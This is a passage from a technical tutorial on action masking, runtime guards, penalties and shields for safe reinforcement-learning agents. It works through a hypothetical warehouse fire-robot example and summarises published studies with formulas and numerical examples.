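| Rounds of questions before acting, cautious | 26.3 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

An ordinary learner without human help died more than 16 times before it found the best route. The warnings clearly reduced deaths in both settings. The further gain from hypothetical queries was statistically significant only in the relaxed setting.

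Kazantzidis and colleagues also timed 40 participants as they trained a small wheeled robot on a wooden copy of the island. On average, participants took 3.8 seconds to choose between two actions, 1.2 seconds to give or withhold a warning, and 2.5 seconds to judge a hypothetical action. With practice, they completed the training in about four minutes. Kazantzidis and colleagues estimate that a person who instead watched the agent and stepped in when necessary would need about 12 minutes to achieve similar safety.

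The death counts in the table come from simulations with a teacher that never makes mistakes. For the robot trials, Kazantzidis and colleagues chose training runs in which no deaths occurred, and they excluded two participants who made too many errors. The trials therefore measure how long training takes, not how safe it is. If a real person forgets a warning, the agent may take the catastrophic action immediately.

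Part of the method turns answers about individual cases into something close to a written rule. When the agent finds two or more catastrophic actions in the same state, it stores the combination as a "deadly pattern" and avoids it during and after training. For example, it may learn not to turn left or right on a bridge. Staff could review a list of such patterns much more easily than the weights of a neural network.

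This kind of questioning should happen before an emergency, because the agent has to stop and wait for answers. A simulated warehouse could present open solvent and a spreading fire as often as necessary. But the island has only four moves and at most a few dozen squares, so the about 26 rounds of questions there are a poor guide to how many a building with 150 stations would need.

### Boundaries drawn from past data

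Designers can also draw a boundary without asking anyone, by treating whatever people have done before as acceptable. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, using hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their software finds a compact region of patient conditions and treatments that leaves out no more than a set share of the records. It then looks for a better treatment policy while limiting how often the policy leaves that region.

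The limit applies to both treatments and the conditions they lead to. A familiar drug at a familiar dose can, over several steps, bring a patient into a condition that the records don't cover, where the software's predictions are unreliable. The method shapes the policy during training rather than checking each recommendation at the bedside, as a mask would. It guarantees that the policy stays inside the region with high probability.

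Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with the clinicians' decisions. They calculated this from old records, and no patient received the recommended treatments. Their proof applies to a boundary made of polynomials, but the experiments used simpler approximations.

A boundary based on past data shows only whether something is familiar, not whether it is safe. Yan and colleagues add separate limits based on medical knowledge because the records may include unsafe treatments. If warehouse staff had left solvent open during every lunch break for years, the practice would fall inside the boundary despite the hazard. During the first serious fire, nearly every useful response would fall outside it. Past data is therefore a poor substitute for judgement in an emergency, though it can show where the agent's predictions deserve less trust.

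### From a sentence to a test

Once people have stated a rule, someone has to translate it into conditions that software can check. A colleague would understand "pack flammable goods before leaving" at once, but a program needs a definition of almost every word. The thresholds below are invented for this example.

| Words in the rule | Condition to check | Source of the data | Threshold | If the data is missing |
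|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable goods | Hazard class and quantity at the station | Stock record | 1 litre or more | Assume flammable |
| Pack | Container sealed | Lid sensor | Closed for at least 5 seconds | Assume open |
| Leaving | Action takes the robot away from the container | List of candidate actions | More than 2 metres | Not applicable |

If $F$ means "flammable goods are present" and $P$ means "the container is sealed", the condition for leaving is

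$$\neg F \lor P,$$

or in words, either the goods are not flammable or the container is sealed. The mask gives every action that involves leaving a 1 if this holds and a 0 if it doesn't.

Each of the two facts can be true, false or unknown, which makes nine combinations. In five of them, the robot may leave regardless of any missing value, for example when the goods are known to be harmless and the lid sensor has failed. One combination, flammable goods in an open container, always blocks the robot from leaving. In the remaining three, the outcome depends on the default for missing data.

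The table assumes the worst in those three cases, but this is cautious only if the robot is safe where it is. If smoke disables the lid sensor, the robot can't leave a burning station even though it has sealed the container. Sensors are most likely to fail in the emergencies that people write such rules for. A designer should therefore choose the default and the fallback action together, and perhaps use a different default once the fire is within a few metres.

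When the condition has to hold also matters. A sensor shows whether the container is sealed now, but the warehouse agent schedules jobs in future slots, so its mask has to check whether the robot will have sealed the container by the time the job begins. The mask can work this out from the planned sequence of steps, provided the robot follows the plan.

### When the agent sees only images

The test for leaving assumes that some record contains the facts $F$ and $P$. A robot with only a camera has pixels, but the rule refers to "sealed". Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) address this gap in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. People write a condition for each action in terms of simple facts and list impossible combinations of facts, such as a container being both sealed and open. The software learns to recognise the facts in the images.

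Nobody has to label those facts, because after each action the software receives only a yes or no on whether the action violated a constraint. A neural network turns the image into probabilities for all the combinations of facts, and a logical circuit gives the impossible ones a probability of zero. The software takes the most probable combination as its description of the scene and masks every action whose condition fails. People can inspect the facts in that description, which they couldn't do if a network predicted the valid actions directly.

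Han and colleagues tested the method on 16 puzzle tasks. In the largest image-based one, the agent fills in a 5×5 Sudoku with handwritten digits, which involves 125 facts and 782 logical clauses. Across the tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training runs with the method contained a violation, compared with 14.9% to 100% for a standard learner without a mask. The method's violations were most common early in training, before the network could read the images.

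The logic also lets the agent learn more from each mistake. When Han and colleagues trained it on a single bad move, the probabilities of four moves fell, whereas a learner that relied on penalties avoided only the move it had seen.

Choosing the most probable description is a weakness for safety. Suppose the only doubt is about the lid, and the network assigns a 55% probability to its being sealed. The mask then treats the container as sealed and lets the robot leave. A designer who cares more about fires than delays would want a higher threshold, perhaps 99%. The method can help a program detect whether a container is sealed, but it relies on known, correct rules, so people still have to know that sealing matters. Han and colleagues leave wrong or missing rules to future work.

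### Combining masks

A real system will have several masks, for example one for equipment and one for dangerous goods. Stappert and colleagues define two ways to combine them. The first permits an action only if both masks permit it:

$$(m_1 \oplus m_2)(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_1(s,a) = 1 \text{ and } m_2(s,a) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The other gives one mask priority:

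$$(m_1 \otimes m_2)(s,a) = \begin{cases} m_1(s,a) & \text{if } m_1 \text{ blocks at least one action in } s \\ m_2(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ranking masks by priority is useful when they contain recommendations. In one of Stappert and colleagues' problems, a car factory stores cars in a buffer and rearranges them to reduce colour changes in the paint shop. One mask permits only taking a car of the current colour out of the buffer. Another permits only putting a car of that colour into an empty lane. When both apply, no action satisfies both, so without a ranking the agent would have no actions to choose from. With one, it follows the more important recommendation.

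Giving one safety rule priority over another can be dangerous. Suppose a robot is at a station with a running scanner and an open solvent container. The scanner mask blocks repairs while the scanner runs, and the solvent mask blocks leaving while the container is open. A designer who considers the scanner more urgent gives its mask priority.

| Candidate action | Scanner mask | Solvent mask | Both must permit | Scanner mask has priority |
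|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the scanner | 0 | 1 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Leave by the east door | 1 | 0 | Blocked | Permitted |
| Leave by the west door | 1 | 0 | Blocked | Permitted |
| Seal the container | 1 | 1 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | Permitted | Permitted |

The scanner mask blocks one action, so the software ignores the solvent mask. The robot may now leave the open solvent by either door, although the scanner rule has nothing to do with doors. If someone switches the scanner off, the scanner mask blocks nothing, so the solvent mask applies again and the robot may not use either door. While the scanner is running, adding the ban on repairs increases the number of permitted actions from three, under the solvent mask alone, to four. Reversing the priority doesn't help, because the robot could then repair the running scanner.

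Stappert and colleagues avoid the worst of this in the paint shop. They use priority only among the recommendations, and combine the result with a mask for invalid actions under the rule that both must permit. The same structure would suit a warehouse, with all the safety bans in the outer mask:

$$m_{\text{safety}} \oplus (m_{\text{advice 1}} \otimes m_{\text{advice 2}})$$

This can still leave the agent with no permitted action. If the advice permits only the east door and a safety rule blocks that door, the software should drop the advice and keep the rule.

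Two safety rules can also conflict. When the fire is within five metres, "do not leave open solvent" and "leave if the fire is within five metres" block both leaving and staying, and no general operator can determine which danger is worse. People have to decide that in advance and write an exception into the rule: "do not leave open solvent unless the fire is within five metres." The exception lifts only that ban, and the other bans in the solvent mask still apply.

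## Building the screen into training and decision

Checking every decision against the mask is enough to keep a trained agent from taking forbidden actions. An agent that is still learning needs more than this check, because it judges present actions partly by the actions it expects to take later. If those include forbidden ones, its estimates will be wrong even though it never breaks a rule. Where to apply the mask depends on whether the agent learns Q-values, as the warehouse agent does, or a probability for each action.

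### Agents that learn Q-values

An agent that learns Q-values needs the mask when it picks the best action, when it explores at random, and when it computes the target it learns from. A training step runs as follows:

1. The software computes the mask for the current state.
2. With a set probability, the agent explores by picking at random from the permitted set.
3. Otherwise, it sets the Q-values of blocked actions to minus infinity and takes the action with the highest remaining value.
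4. The software carries out the action and stores the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the next state's mask.
5. Later, the agent draws this record from memory and moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target.

The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action the agent can take next:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, m(s',a') = 1} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the condition under the maximum restricts the search to permitted actions. Take a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.97. In the next state, the best permitted action has a Q-value of 2, and a blocked action has a Q-value of 9. With the mask, the target is

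$$1 + 0.97 \times 2 = 2.94.$$

If the programmer leaves the mask out of this step, it is

$$1 + 0.97 \times 9 = 9.73.$$

The agent can never collect the 9, and because it never takes the blocked action, no experience corrects that estimate. The error then spreads to earlier steps. If the step before also earns a reward of 1, its target is 10.44 instead of 3.85. The agent learns to seek out states in which a forbidden action looks attractive. For example, a robot might head for a station with open solvent because moving on without closing it would save time, but the mask would then block that move.

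A Double DQN needs to apply the mask when it picks the next action. Its second network doesn't remove the error in a blocked action's estimated value, because neither network has been trained on that action.

Guo and colleagues' published formula leaves the mask out of the target. If their code does the same, the targets could be too high, because most Q-values in the warehouse are negative. A new network's outputs usually start near zero, so a blocked action that the agent never tries may keep a value near zero, higher than that of any permitted action. With a reward of −0.05 and a best permitted value of −0.22, the correct target is −0.26. If a blocked action has a value of 0, the target is −0.05, which leaves out the later damage. The real error may be smaller, because training on permitted actions also shifts the network's estimates for blocked ones.

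The stored masks can also go out of date. If staff change a rule during training, the masks in old records still follow the old rule. It is safer to store the facts behind the mask, such as whether the container was sealed, and recompute the mask when the agent uses the record.

### Agents that learn probabilities

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent's network gives each action a score called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

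$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{l(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{l(s,b)}}$$

To apply a mask, Stappert and colleagues set the logits of blocked actions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, those actions get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the other actions sum to 1. In their example, three actions have equal logits, so each has a probability of 1/3. Blocking the third action changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The agent explores by sampling from these probabilities, so exploration needs no separate mask.

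The learning update must also use the masked probabilities. It raises the probability of an action that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of one that turned out worse. If a programmer filters out blocked actions when the agent samples but calculates the update from the original probabilities, the agent would take the first action half the time, while the update would treat it as a one-in-three choice. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison by Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón in which this shortcut worked only when there were few actions.

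Most of these agents also estimate the value of each state, but they learn it from what happened after the actions they took, without searching for the highest Q-value. If the mask was on during those runs, the state values already reflect it, so the target error from the previous example does not arise in the same form.

Programmers often replace minus infinity with a large negative number. If that number is −20 and the two permitted actions in the example have logits of 1, the blocked action has a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. But this probability depends on the permitted logits, and if they both fell to −19, it would rise to about 16%. For a safety rule, the software should therefore use true minus infinity or check the sampled action again.

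### Penalties and corrections after the choice

Designers can also leave every action available and penalise the unsafe ones, or let the agent choose and then correct any unsafe choice. A correction can *replace* the action with any safe one, or *project* it, which means moving it to the nearest safe one.

| Method | What happens to a forbidden action | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | The agent never gets to choose it | A list of separate actions and a rule that software can check in advance |
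| Penalty or cost limit | The agent can take it, at a cost | Harm that is tolerable in small amounts or hard to check in advance |
| Replacement | The software substitutes another action | A trusted backup action exists |
| Projection | The software changes it as little as possible | Speeds, forces and other continuous quantities |

Penalties are the easiest to add, but the agent has to break a rule repeatedly before it learns to avoid the penalty. Stappert and colleagues gave their unmasked paint-shop agent a reward of −10 for every invalid move. It took 500,000 steps to reach positive rewards, whereas an agent with a mask for invalid moves earned positive rewards from the first episode. Those invalid moves were harmless, but an agent that had to learn about open solvent this way would cause many simulated fires, and the training wouldn't guarantee that it stopped causing them afterwards.

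The penalty's size is also hard to set. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to discourage a simulated robot from triggering its emergency controller. A penalty of 0.01 made no difference, but with a penalty of 0.1 the robot put avoiding the controller above its task, which it performed badly.

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained agents to steer a ball or a spaceship without leaving a safe region, and penalised them for coming too close to its boundary. They tried six distances at which the penalty began. None prevented violations, and the best distance differed from task to task with no clear pattern.

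Training an agent with a limit on total cost helped with one problem that Thumm and colleagues could not handle by checking actions in advance. Their robot had to press the correct button among several, and a button could become the wrong one at the moment of contact. The agent trained with the limit pressed far fewer wrong buttons. But on a harder task with a robot arm near a person, the same method failed to produce an agent that both did its job and rarely triggered the emergency controller.

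Continuous actions make masks impractical. A robot that can choose any speed between 0 and 3 metres per second has infinitely many possible actions. A designer can replace that range with a short list of speeds, but ten settings for each of six joints make a million combinations.

Dalal and colleagues use projection instead. Their software learns how an action changes a measured quantity, such as temperature, over one time step:

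$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

Here $c(s)$ is the present measurement and $g(s)$ is its sensitivity to the action. If the prediction exceeds the limit $C$, the software subtracts just enough from the action to bring it back to the limit:

$$a^{*} = a - \lambda g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^{\top}a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right)$$

For example, a robot at 40°C is driving towards a fire, and each metre per second of speed adds 5°C by the next step. The limit is 50°C. The agent chooses 3 metres per second, which would bring the temperature to 55°C. The correction factor $\lambda$ is $(15 + 40 - 50)/25 = 0.2$, so the software reduces the speed by $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. At 2 metres per second, the robot reaches exactly 50°C.

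With this correction, the agents never crossed the boundary in any of ten training runs on each of the four tasks. In the spaceship tasks, they were also the only agents that learned to reach the target. These results exclude a preparatory phase in which the software ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to learn the sensitivities, ending an episode whenever the agent crossed a limit. The formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, which is false for a robot with a fire on one side and a person on the other. It further assumes that a single step can correct the problem, which is false for a heavy vehicle at full speed. Dalal and colleagues allowed for momentum by setting their limits a little inside the true boundary.

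Thumm and colleagues compared projection with replacement on a robot arm working next to a simulated person. Emergency stops already kept the arm safe, so the comparison was about how often it needed them. Without corrections, the trained arm triggered a stop in 2.5% of steps. Both methods cut this to about 0.25%, and projection reduced performance slightly. Replacement did less well in the tasks with a wheeled robot because it drew substitutes at random and often failed to find a safe one. Projection starts from the agent's intended action, so it is more useful for actions that can be adjusted slightly, such as moving at a certain speed or in a certain direction, than for discrete ones such as "repair the scanner".

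Corrections can also lead the agent to credit the wrong action. Suppose the agent chooses to leave the open solvent, and the software makes the robot seal it instead. If the memory records "leave" with the good result of sealing, the agent learns that leaving works well.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this by changing how interventions appear in the training data. A backup policy takes over in the real environment whenever the agent proposes an action clearly more dangerous than the backup's own choice, but the training data show the run ending at that point with a reward of −1. The agent therefore learns not to propose such actions, and the finished policy can operate without the backup.

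They prove a limit on how much reward this costs compared with any other policy, including the best safe one:

$$V^{*} - V \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon$$

$V^{*}$ and $V$ are the expected total rewards of the comparison policy and the learned one. $P$ is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger the backup, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner falls short of the best score in the modified task. With a discount factor of 0.97 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is about 33. If $P$ is 1%, the first term allows a loss of 0.67, or 2% of that total. If $P$ is 50%, it allows a loss of the entire total, so an overcautious backup makes the guarantee on reward useless.

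The safety guarantee also depends on the backup. The learned policy's chance of entering an unsafe state is at most the backup's chance plus $\varepsilon$, so if the backup fails 5% of the time, the guaranteed limit can't be lower than 5%.

### Actions the agent rarely gets to use

An unmasked agent can also unlearn a useful action before it has a chance to use it. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues studied this in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), using Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are valid at a time. The agent has to descend a ladder to reach deeper floors, but the "descend" action does nothing away from the ladder.

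At first the agent tries "descend" in many places where it is useless, and each update lowers that action's logit. The network uses the same weights in every state, so these updates also lower the logit of "descend" at the ladder, which the agent hasn't reached yet. By the time it gets there, it almost never tries "descend", the action it needs. Zabounidis and colleagues call this *valid action suppression*.

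They prove a bound for the first state $s^{*}$ in which an action $a$ is valid. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for all $n$ actions and makes $T$ updates before it reaches $s^{*}$, then

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^{*}) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

$K_T$ is the total amount by which the updates have lowered the action's logit at $s^{*}$. The action's probability shrinks at least exponentially as $K_T$ grows. With 43 actions, the probability starts at about 1 in 43, and once $K_T$ reaches 5, it is at most about 1 in 6,400.

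The measurements fit this pattern. Without masks, the probability of "descend" at a ladder fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With masks, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

A common remedy is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. It sets a floor under the probability:

$$\pi_\infty(a \mid s^{*}) \ge \exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

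Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. The guaranteed floor is negligible for small weights. With a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.97, a floor of 1% requires a weight of about 7. At that weight, the agent would gain more from acting unpredictably than from doing its task. The actual probability can stay well above the floor, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

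Masking matters for emergency actions because they are rarely valid. A rule might permit cutting the power to a station only during a fire. An unmasked agent that trains mostly in ordinary conditions could learn to avoid that action long before it encounters a fire. A mask prevents this by keeping the blocked action out of the training update.

The theorem does not cover every safety rule, however. It assumes that an invalid action is always worse for the agent's reward than the best valid one. This is true of trying to descend where there is no ladder, but often false of dangerous shortcuts. In the earlier example of the running scanner, the forbidden repair had the highest Q-value, so training without a mask would make that repair more likely. The proof also treats the network's internal features as fixed, although real training changes them.

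Suppression delayed learning more than it limited the final result. After a billion steps in Craftax, the masked agents scored 4% to 13% higher than the unmasked ones, depending on the type of network. In a smaller version of the game, one type of network did slightly better without masks. The case for masks is therefore stronger when training time is short or when the rare action prevents a disaster.

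### When the mask disappears

An agent that has always had a mask learns nothing about when an action is valid. In the same experiments, Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks from trained agents. They also tested agents with an added *feasibility classifier*, a part of the network that learns to predict which actions are valid and can supply the mask when the agent is in use. The table gives the Craftax scores for the most capable type of network.

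| Training | Score with true masks | Score without true masks |
|---|---|---|
| No masks | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Masks | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Masks and classifier | 48.8 | 43.2, with predicted masks |

The agent with masks alone performed much worse, even in a simple corridor task. Its score there fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.3 because it didn't know when to open a door.

The classifier shares most of its network with the policy, so learning to predict validity also changes how the agent represents its surroundings. During training, the true masks serve as the correct answers. Errors count for more if they would change the agent's choice, so wrongly blocking the action it prefers matters more than wrongly blocking one it would not choose. This weighting was important, as the score with predicted masks was only 21.2 under a more standard method that ignored the agent's choices.

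The agent with the classifier scored 11% lower with predicted masks than with true masks. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of only 2% because they compare its score of 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent that never had masks. Using predicted masks therefore gave roughly the same performance as training without masks, but it also lets people inspect and correct the predictions.

That result is useful for a game but not good enough for a safety rule. The classifier was right 99% of the time. If that accuracy applies to each action and the errors are independent, the classifier has a 35% chance of making at least one mistake in a state with 43 actions. A mistake usually wastes a turn in Craftax, but it could leave solvent open beside a fire in the warehouse. A safety designer would also weight errors by the harm they could cause, not by how much they change the agent's choice.

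If the true rule is available in operation, the agent should keep using it. A predictor makes more sense when a simulator provides a fact that no sensor on the real robot can measure. If the mask fails while the agent is running, for example because the stock database goes offline, the software should switch to a fallback action instead of letting the agent continue without the mask. The 45.6-scoring agent's dependence on the mask became visible only once the mask was gone.

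### Teaching the rules to the agent

Lassoued and colleagues also want agents to learn some of their constraints. They study job-shop scheduling, in which each job must pass through several machines in a fixed order and the agent tries to finish all the jobs as early as possible. New jobs arrive at random, and machines break down. A Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places as work progresses, determines which actions are possible at each moment.

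Lassoued and colleagues use the term *gradient-free masking* for the usual method, which sets blocked logits to a large negative number. A blocked action then has a probability of practically zero, so the update doesn't change its logit, and the agent follows the rule without learning it.

*Gradient-based masking* adds a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda \sum_{a \text{ invalid}} \pi(a \mid s)$$

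This is the total probability of all invalid actions, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the designer chooses. Training now lowers the logits of invalid actions directly, so the agent gradually learns to avoid them by itself.

However, this pressure weakens as invalid actions become less likely. For a single invalid action with probability $p$, the pressure on its logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.22 at $p = 1/3$ to 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$, a factor of about 22. The probability approaches zero but never reaches it, so a safety rule still needs a hard mask during operation.

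Lassoued and colleagues choose between the two methods by type of constraint. They apply gradient-free masking to breakdowns, because these are outside events that the agent gains nothing by learning. They propose gradient-based masking for the permanent rules of the job shop. The same division would suit the warehouse. The agent may as well learn "Shut the scanner down before repairing it", because that rule holds every day. Gradient-free masking would suit "Station 12 is closed because of smoke", since that will be false tomorrow.

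There is no evidence yet that the gradient-based method works better. Lassoued and colleagues compared only masked and unmasked training, on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. When the unmasked agent picked an invalid action, the software replaced it with a random valid one. That agent's rewards fluctuated more and ended lower. Their published algorithm includes the hard mask but not the extra term, so it is unclear how much the learned constraints contributed to any of their results.

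### A second check before the action runs

A mask checks an action when the agent chooses it, but someone may open a container a second later, or staff may add a rule after training has finished. A *runtime guard* therefore checks the chosen action again just before the machine carries it out and replaces it if necessary.

Nazamdin and Reid (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Aware Transmission Scheduling in Seismic Wireless Sensor Networks*, combine a training mask with such a guard. Every hour, a controller in their simulated network of solar-powered earthquake sensors picks one sensor to transmit or keeps them all silent. The mask blocks sensors that are dead, low on battery or too far from the earthquake. The guard then checks the health of the whole network. If the chosen sensor would fall below its battery reserve or has done too much of the work, the guard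 picks another, using a score that combines spare battery and fair sharing of the load.

With 30 sensors, the system transmitted successfully 99.46% of the time. Compared with an unconstrained agent, it earned 11.4% more reward and kept 15.4% more sensors alive. Compared with a simple rule that always chose the closest sensor, it kept 58.3% more alive but earned 6.2% less reward. The constraints increased the agent's reward because they kept sensors alive, and a dead sensor yields no later reward. Constraints that protect something the reward doesn't measure, such as bystanders or stock, would not increase it in this way.

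Nazamdin and Reid describe their constraints as guaranteeing battery preservation, but about a third of the sensors still died. A guard can stop a sensor with a weak battery from transmitting, but the sensor uses power even when it isn't transmitting, and none of the remaining actions can increase the sunlight that charges it.

The guard's main practical advantage over a mask that the agent has trained with is that it needs no retraining, so staff can tighten a threshold and use it the same day. Frequent corrections are a warning sign, though, because they put the agent in situations it didn't choose and may not have learned to handle. If the guard keeps enforcing the same new rule, the designers should add that rule to the mask and retrain the agent.

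A guard that reads the same records as the mask will repeat the mask's mistakes, such as treating mislabelled solvent as detergent. A camera that checks for an open lid would be a more useful second check than another query to the same database.

### When nothing is permitted

If the mask blocks every candidate, the algorithms above fail. The softmax divides zero by zero. A Q-learning agent compares values that are all minus infinity, and common numerical libraries such as NumPy break the tie by returning the first item. In the fire example, the first item is "at once", which the rule about sealing forbids. The software must therefore check for an empty permitted set before the agent chooses.

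The simplest way to ensure that the list of permitted actions is never empty is to include an action that every mask permits. Nazamdin and Reid's controller can always order silence, for example, but this is not always safe. Silence during an earthquake means a missed report, and their reward function deducts a point for it.

Thumm and colleagues go further and verify the fallback before the robot needs it. At each time step, their software plans one step of the intended movement followed by a complete emergency stop, then calculates everywhere the robot and the obstacles could be during that sequence. If they can't collide, the robot takes the step. If they might, it carries out the stop verified one step earlier. Because the robot begins at a standstill and takes only steps that are followed by a verified stop, it always has one ready.

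The argument holds only if a stopped robot is safe. Thumm and colleagues had to leave the buttons out of their guarantee because a robot resting against a button could be in violation as soon as the button changed. A robot stopped beside a fire has the same problem. For a warehouse, the fallback might have to be "drive to the nearest clear exit". Before the robot entered a station, the software would have to check that the robot could get out again, because checking only at the moment of danger may be too late.

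If the rules themselves conflict, designers can rank them in advance. The software starts with all candidates and applies the rules one at a time, from the most important to the least. It skips any rule that would leave nothing. Suppose a fire is within five metres of a robot at a station with open solvent and a broken scanner, and the east door leads into a burning station:

| Rule, in order of importance | Candidates it blocks | Candidates left |
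|---|---|---|
| Do not enter a burning station | Leave by the east door | West door, seal the container, repair the scanner |
| Do not stay within five metres of a fire | Seal the container, repair the scanner | West door |
| Do not leave open solvent | Leave by either door | None, so the software skips this rule |

The robot leaves by the west door. If the designers had ranked the solvent rule above the five-metre rule, the robot would have stayed, and the agent would have chosen between sealing and repairing. Ranking the rules means choosing whether to risk the robot or the building, so the people responsible for both should set the order.

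Unlike Stappert and colleagues' priority operator, the software here skips a lower-priority rule only if obeying it is impossible. It should never skip certain rules, such as a ban on driving into people. If those rules alone eliminate every action on the list, it should use the fallback. It should also record every skipped rule, because a rule skipped every week probably needs rewriting.

Calling a person suits conflicts that nobody foresaw, but the robot has to do something while it waits. It should start the fallback when it sends the call and continue if nobody answers. The message should list each blocked action and the rule that blocked it. A message such as "No permitted action at station 12" would leave the supervisor to work out the problem while the fire spreads.

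Training should include these dead ends. If the fallback is an ordinary action such as waiting, the agent can learn a Q-value for it and use that value in the target. If the fallback hands control to a person or another program, the designer can end the training run at that point with a penalty, as Wagener and colleagues do when their backup takes over. This gives the agent a reason to avoid states in which its rules leave it no choice, for example by sealing the solvent while the fire is still far away.

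## How much time the screen saves or costs

With action screening, "faster" can mean that the agent acts without waiting for a person's approval, that the software evaluates fewer actions at each decision, or that the agent needs fewer training steps. Shorter training has the most experimental support, but it doesn't speed up decisions once the agent is in use, such as during a fire. Using the screen to reduce the number of actions evaluated speeds up some kinds of agent but slightly slows others, including the kind in the warehouse study. Guo and colleagues claim faster decisions in that study but never measured decision speed.

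### When fewer actions means less time

Suppose an agent has 200 candidate actions and evaluates each one by simulating its consequences, which takes 5 ms. (The times in this example are invented.) Without a screen, a decision takes 200 × 5 = 1,000 ms. With a screen, the software first checks the rules for every action, at 0.01 ms each, and then simulates only the 40 actions that pass:

$$200 \times 0.01 + 40 \times 5 = 202 \text{ ms}$$

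Now suppose the agent uses a neural network that estimates the values of all 200 actions in a single 2 ms pass. Blocking 160 of them saves no time, because the network computes all 200 values anyway. The rule checks still take 2 ms, so the decision takes about 4 ms, twice as long as without the screen.

For an agent that evaluates actions one at a time, let $n$ be the number of candidates, $k$ the number that pass, $c$ the time to check one action and $e$ the time to evaluate one. The screen saves time if $nc + ke < ne$, or

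$$\frac{c}{e} < 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8, so the screen saves time as long as a check takes less than 4 ms. Simple comparisons easily meet this condition, but a rule that needs its own 5 ms simulation does not. With such a rule, the decision would take 1,200 ms unless the software could reuse the check's results in the evaluation.

The screen saves more time when the agent plans several moves ahead. Two moves with 200 candidates each make 40,000 sequences, and evaluating them at 5 ms each takes 200 seconds. If the rules leave 40 candidates at each move, 1,600 sequences remain, and the decision takes about 8 seconds including the checks.

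The warehouse agent evaluates all the positions for a job in one network pass, so the screen can only add to its decision time. The extra time hardly matters when a time step lasts three seconds, but a screen there can be justified only by its effects on safety and training.

### Checking the rules directly

The time a check takes depends on how the software finds out which actions to block. There are three main ways.

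| Method | Work before operation | Work at each decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules checked directly | People write the rules | A few comparisons per action | Covers only the dangers people wrote down |
| Table computed in advance | Hours or days of computing | One look-up | Each added variable multiplies the size |
| Shield computed between decisions | People or software model the surroundings | A calculation that starts before the decision is due | May not finish in time |

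Direct checks usually take little time. Jacobsen, Lischka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Dial-a-Ride*, trained a network to plan routes for shared electric vehicles, one stop at a time. Before each choice, a mask blocks stops that would overload the vehicle, miss a passenger's time window or run down the battery. Building the mask takes $O(N)$ time, which grows in proportion to the number of places $N$, because each place needs a fixed amount of arithmetic.

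Their largest test had 250 passenger requests and ten charging stations. Each request has a pickup and a delivery, so with the stations and the depot there are 511 places to check per decision. A full plan needs at least 500 decisions, or about 255,000 place checks. Doubling the number of requests would roughly double both the work per decision and the number of decisions, so the work per plan would roughly quadruple.

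Jacobsen and colleagues report times for whole plans, which still give an upper limit on the time the mask takes. The network took 9.3 seconds on a data-centre graphics card to compute a plan that served all 250 requests. Spread over 500 decisions, that is at most 19 ms each for the mask and the network's own calculations together.

A conventional search method took two hours, so the network was about 775 times faster. The network builds a plan in one sequence of choices, whereas the search repeatedly takes a plan apart and rebuilds it. The mask doesn't explain the gap. Jacobsen and colleagues also limited the search to two hours, so the ratio partly reflects that choice.

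Some direct checks can account for later steps with little computation. The dial-a-ride mask blocks a stop if the vehicle couldn't reach a charging station or the depot afterwards. The energy needed to get from a place to the nearest charger depends only on the place, so the software can work it out once for each of the 511 places and subtract it from the battery level at each decision. A warehouse could do the same with the distance from each station to the nearest exit, as long as the exits stay open.

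Most hand-written rules don't look ahead. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) tested a lane-keeping rule that forbids a car from steering further right once it is more than halfway to the right edge, with a matching rule for the left. The check takes two comparisons and needs no model of the car. But they point out that such a rule can guarantee safety only for a single step. If a car turns too late, its momentum may carry it off the road even if every action obeys the rule.

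### Tables computed in advance

A shield can account for these delayed dangers because software computes it from a model of what may happen next. In *offline shielding*, the software analyses every combination of state and action before operation and stores the results, so during operation it only has to look up the current state.

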